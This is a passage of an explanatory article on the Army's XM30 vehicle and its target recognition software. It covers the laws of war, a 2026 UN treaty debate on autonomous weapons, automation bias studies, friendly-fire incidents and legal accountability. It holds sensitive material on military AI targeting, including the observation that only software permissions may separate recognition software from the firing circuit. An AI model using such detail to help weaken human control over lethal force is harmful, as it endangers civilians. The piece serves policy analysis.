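The XM30 may not have the same protection. Engineers can keep the firing circuit separate from the computer that runs the recognition software, even with "shoot by wire" controls, but the Army has not said whether they will. If the two share a network, only software permissions will stop the recognition software from firing, and permissions are much easier to change than wiring.

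### The laws of war

The crew must also obey the laws of war. The rule of distinction allows them to attack fighters and military objects but never civilians. Under the rule of precautions, they must do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, try to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions states both rules most fully. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that its forces must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions.

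A label is more useful for some objects than for others. An enemy tank is a military object, so if the label "tank" is correct, the main remaining danger is that the tank is friendly or that its crew is surrendering. The label "pick-up" is much less useful, because the XM30's crew still needs to know who is using the truck and for what. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and software that identifies only vehicle types can't recognise either condition.

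In the earlier worked example, only 31 percent of the alerts were right, so a crew that fired on such alerts without checking further would not be taking feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on how much time the crew has. Two seconds of checking might be all it can manage while a missile team is firing at it, but would be careless if the target were a distant truck that threatened nobody.

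### The treaty debate

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the laws of war, has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and weapons that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the kinds of target and on where and how long the weapons operate. The proposal covers weapons that apply force without a person choosing the specific target, so it excludes software that only cues a gunner.

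Halfway through a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate one within a year.

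The conference needed all 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty, but talks broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Delegates settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives a similar account of the outcome.

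Reports differ on who was responsible for the UN conference's failure. The Guardian focuses on Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both the United States and Russia. Both governments have long argued that existing laws of war are sufficient. American officials also argue that AI can protect civilians by making attacks more precise, a claim Trump repeats in his memorandum.

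A treaty based on the Red Cross's proposals would probably not affect the functions promised for the first XM30s, as long as a person chooses each target. It could restrict a more autonomous later version, but only if the United States joined.

### Can a busy gunner really check the software?

A gunner who studies a target for a minute and one who presses "accept" after half a second have both, formally, selected it. The difference shows up in how many of the software's mistakes get through:

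wrong targets approved = false alerts × share of false alerts that the gunner accepts

The earlier example had 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones. If the gunner accepts one false alert in 20, the crew approves one wrong target. If the gunner accepts half of them, the crew approves ten wrong targets, more than the nine real ones it has found.

Experiments show that people can easily trust software too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task while doing other work. All the students could see the gauges, and some also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted,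 students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

An XM30 crew could overlook a vehicle because no alert appeared, or shoot at a tractor because the software had labelled it a personnel carrier.

The kind of help the software gives also matters. In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested 18 people in a targeting simulation. Some versions of the software only organised information about targets, while others recommended decisions. When software that was usually reliable made a mistake, people's accuracy suffered more if it had been recommending decisions. This is a reason to prefer software that points out possible targets over software that has already aimed the gun. It also suggests that better recognition software will not automatically make gunners better at catching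 its remaining errors.

People can also distrust software too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, Oklahoma, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable. The soldiers at Fort Carson who were wary of their new equipment may have had the same problem.

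Most of the participants were students at computers, so the percentages will not carry over to trained gunners in combat. But trained crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The operators could have refused to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little reason to refuse. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot's operators had been "trained to trust the system's software".

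A gunner's check is also weaker if the gunner has only the information the software already has. If both rely on the same blurred thermal image, their agreement adds little. A second sensor, a report of friendly positions, or a commander with time to look would add more, but in a crew of two the commander may also be the gunner.

### Displays, training and unaided mistakes

Better displays might help. Army researchers writing in a journal from DSIAC (2020), a Pentagon information centre, identified "several critical gaps" in how target recognition displays work with soldiers on foot. A vehicle's display could show the gunner the image briefly before adding the label, so that the gunner forms an opinion first. This would add a second or two, which may be acceptable if the target is a distant truck but dangerous if it is a missile team.

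The Army could also plant false alerts in training and record how often gunners reject them. Gunners would probably learn more from this than from a lecture about the software's limits. In Dzindolet and colleagues' study, explaining why an automated aid might fail made people rely on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

Any fair test has to include the mistakes that crews make without AI. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States lost 20 Bradleys, 17 of them to friendly fire. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software that caught even some errors like these could save lives, despite introducing errors of its own. The Army would need to publish how often crews fire at the wrong object with the software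 on and with it off.

Written rules may not be enough to ensure real control over the decision to fire. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 incorporates, require traceable methods and testing throughout a system's life. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by congressional auditors, in which officials said military AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included target recognition, though Eisner does not link the findings to the XM30. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have separately raised concerns that weak oversight may have led to faulty operations.

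### Who answers for a wrong identification

Suppose an XM30 crew kills a farmer because the software labelled a tractor as an armoured vehicle and the gunner accepted the label. No court can punish the software, so any blame must fall on people or the government.

The gunner might not be guilty of a crime, because an honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a war crime, although a reckless or careless decision can lead to punishment under military law. Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders and for crimes by their soldiers that they should have prevented. A commander who knew that the software failed in snow and still told crews to rely on it in winter would be in a much weaker position than one who had received no warning.

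The United States is responsible under international law when its forces break the laws of war, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Suing the manufacturer in an American court would be difficult because a 1988 Supreme Court decision gives contractors a strong defence if they built equipment to precise, government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care", and the Pentagon's AI principles hold its staff responsible for developing the software as well as using it. But the directive does not divide blame among the gunner, the engineer who chose the alert threshold and the official who approved the model. Each might have acted reasonably, so a serious mistake could have no individual culprit.

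Holding people accountable can make them check a machine's output more carefully. In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This works only if the gunner has time to look properly. After a mistake, investigators would need the image, the label and the time between the alert and the shot to tell whether the gunner was careless or never had a chance to check.
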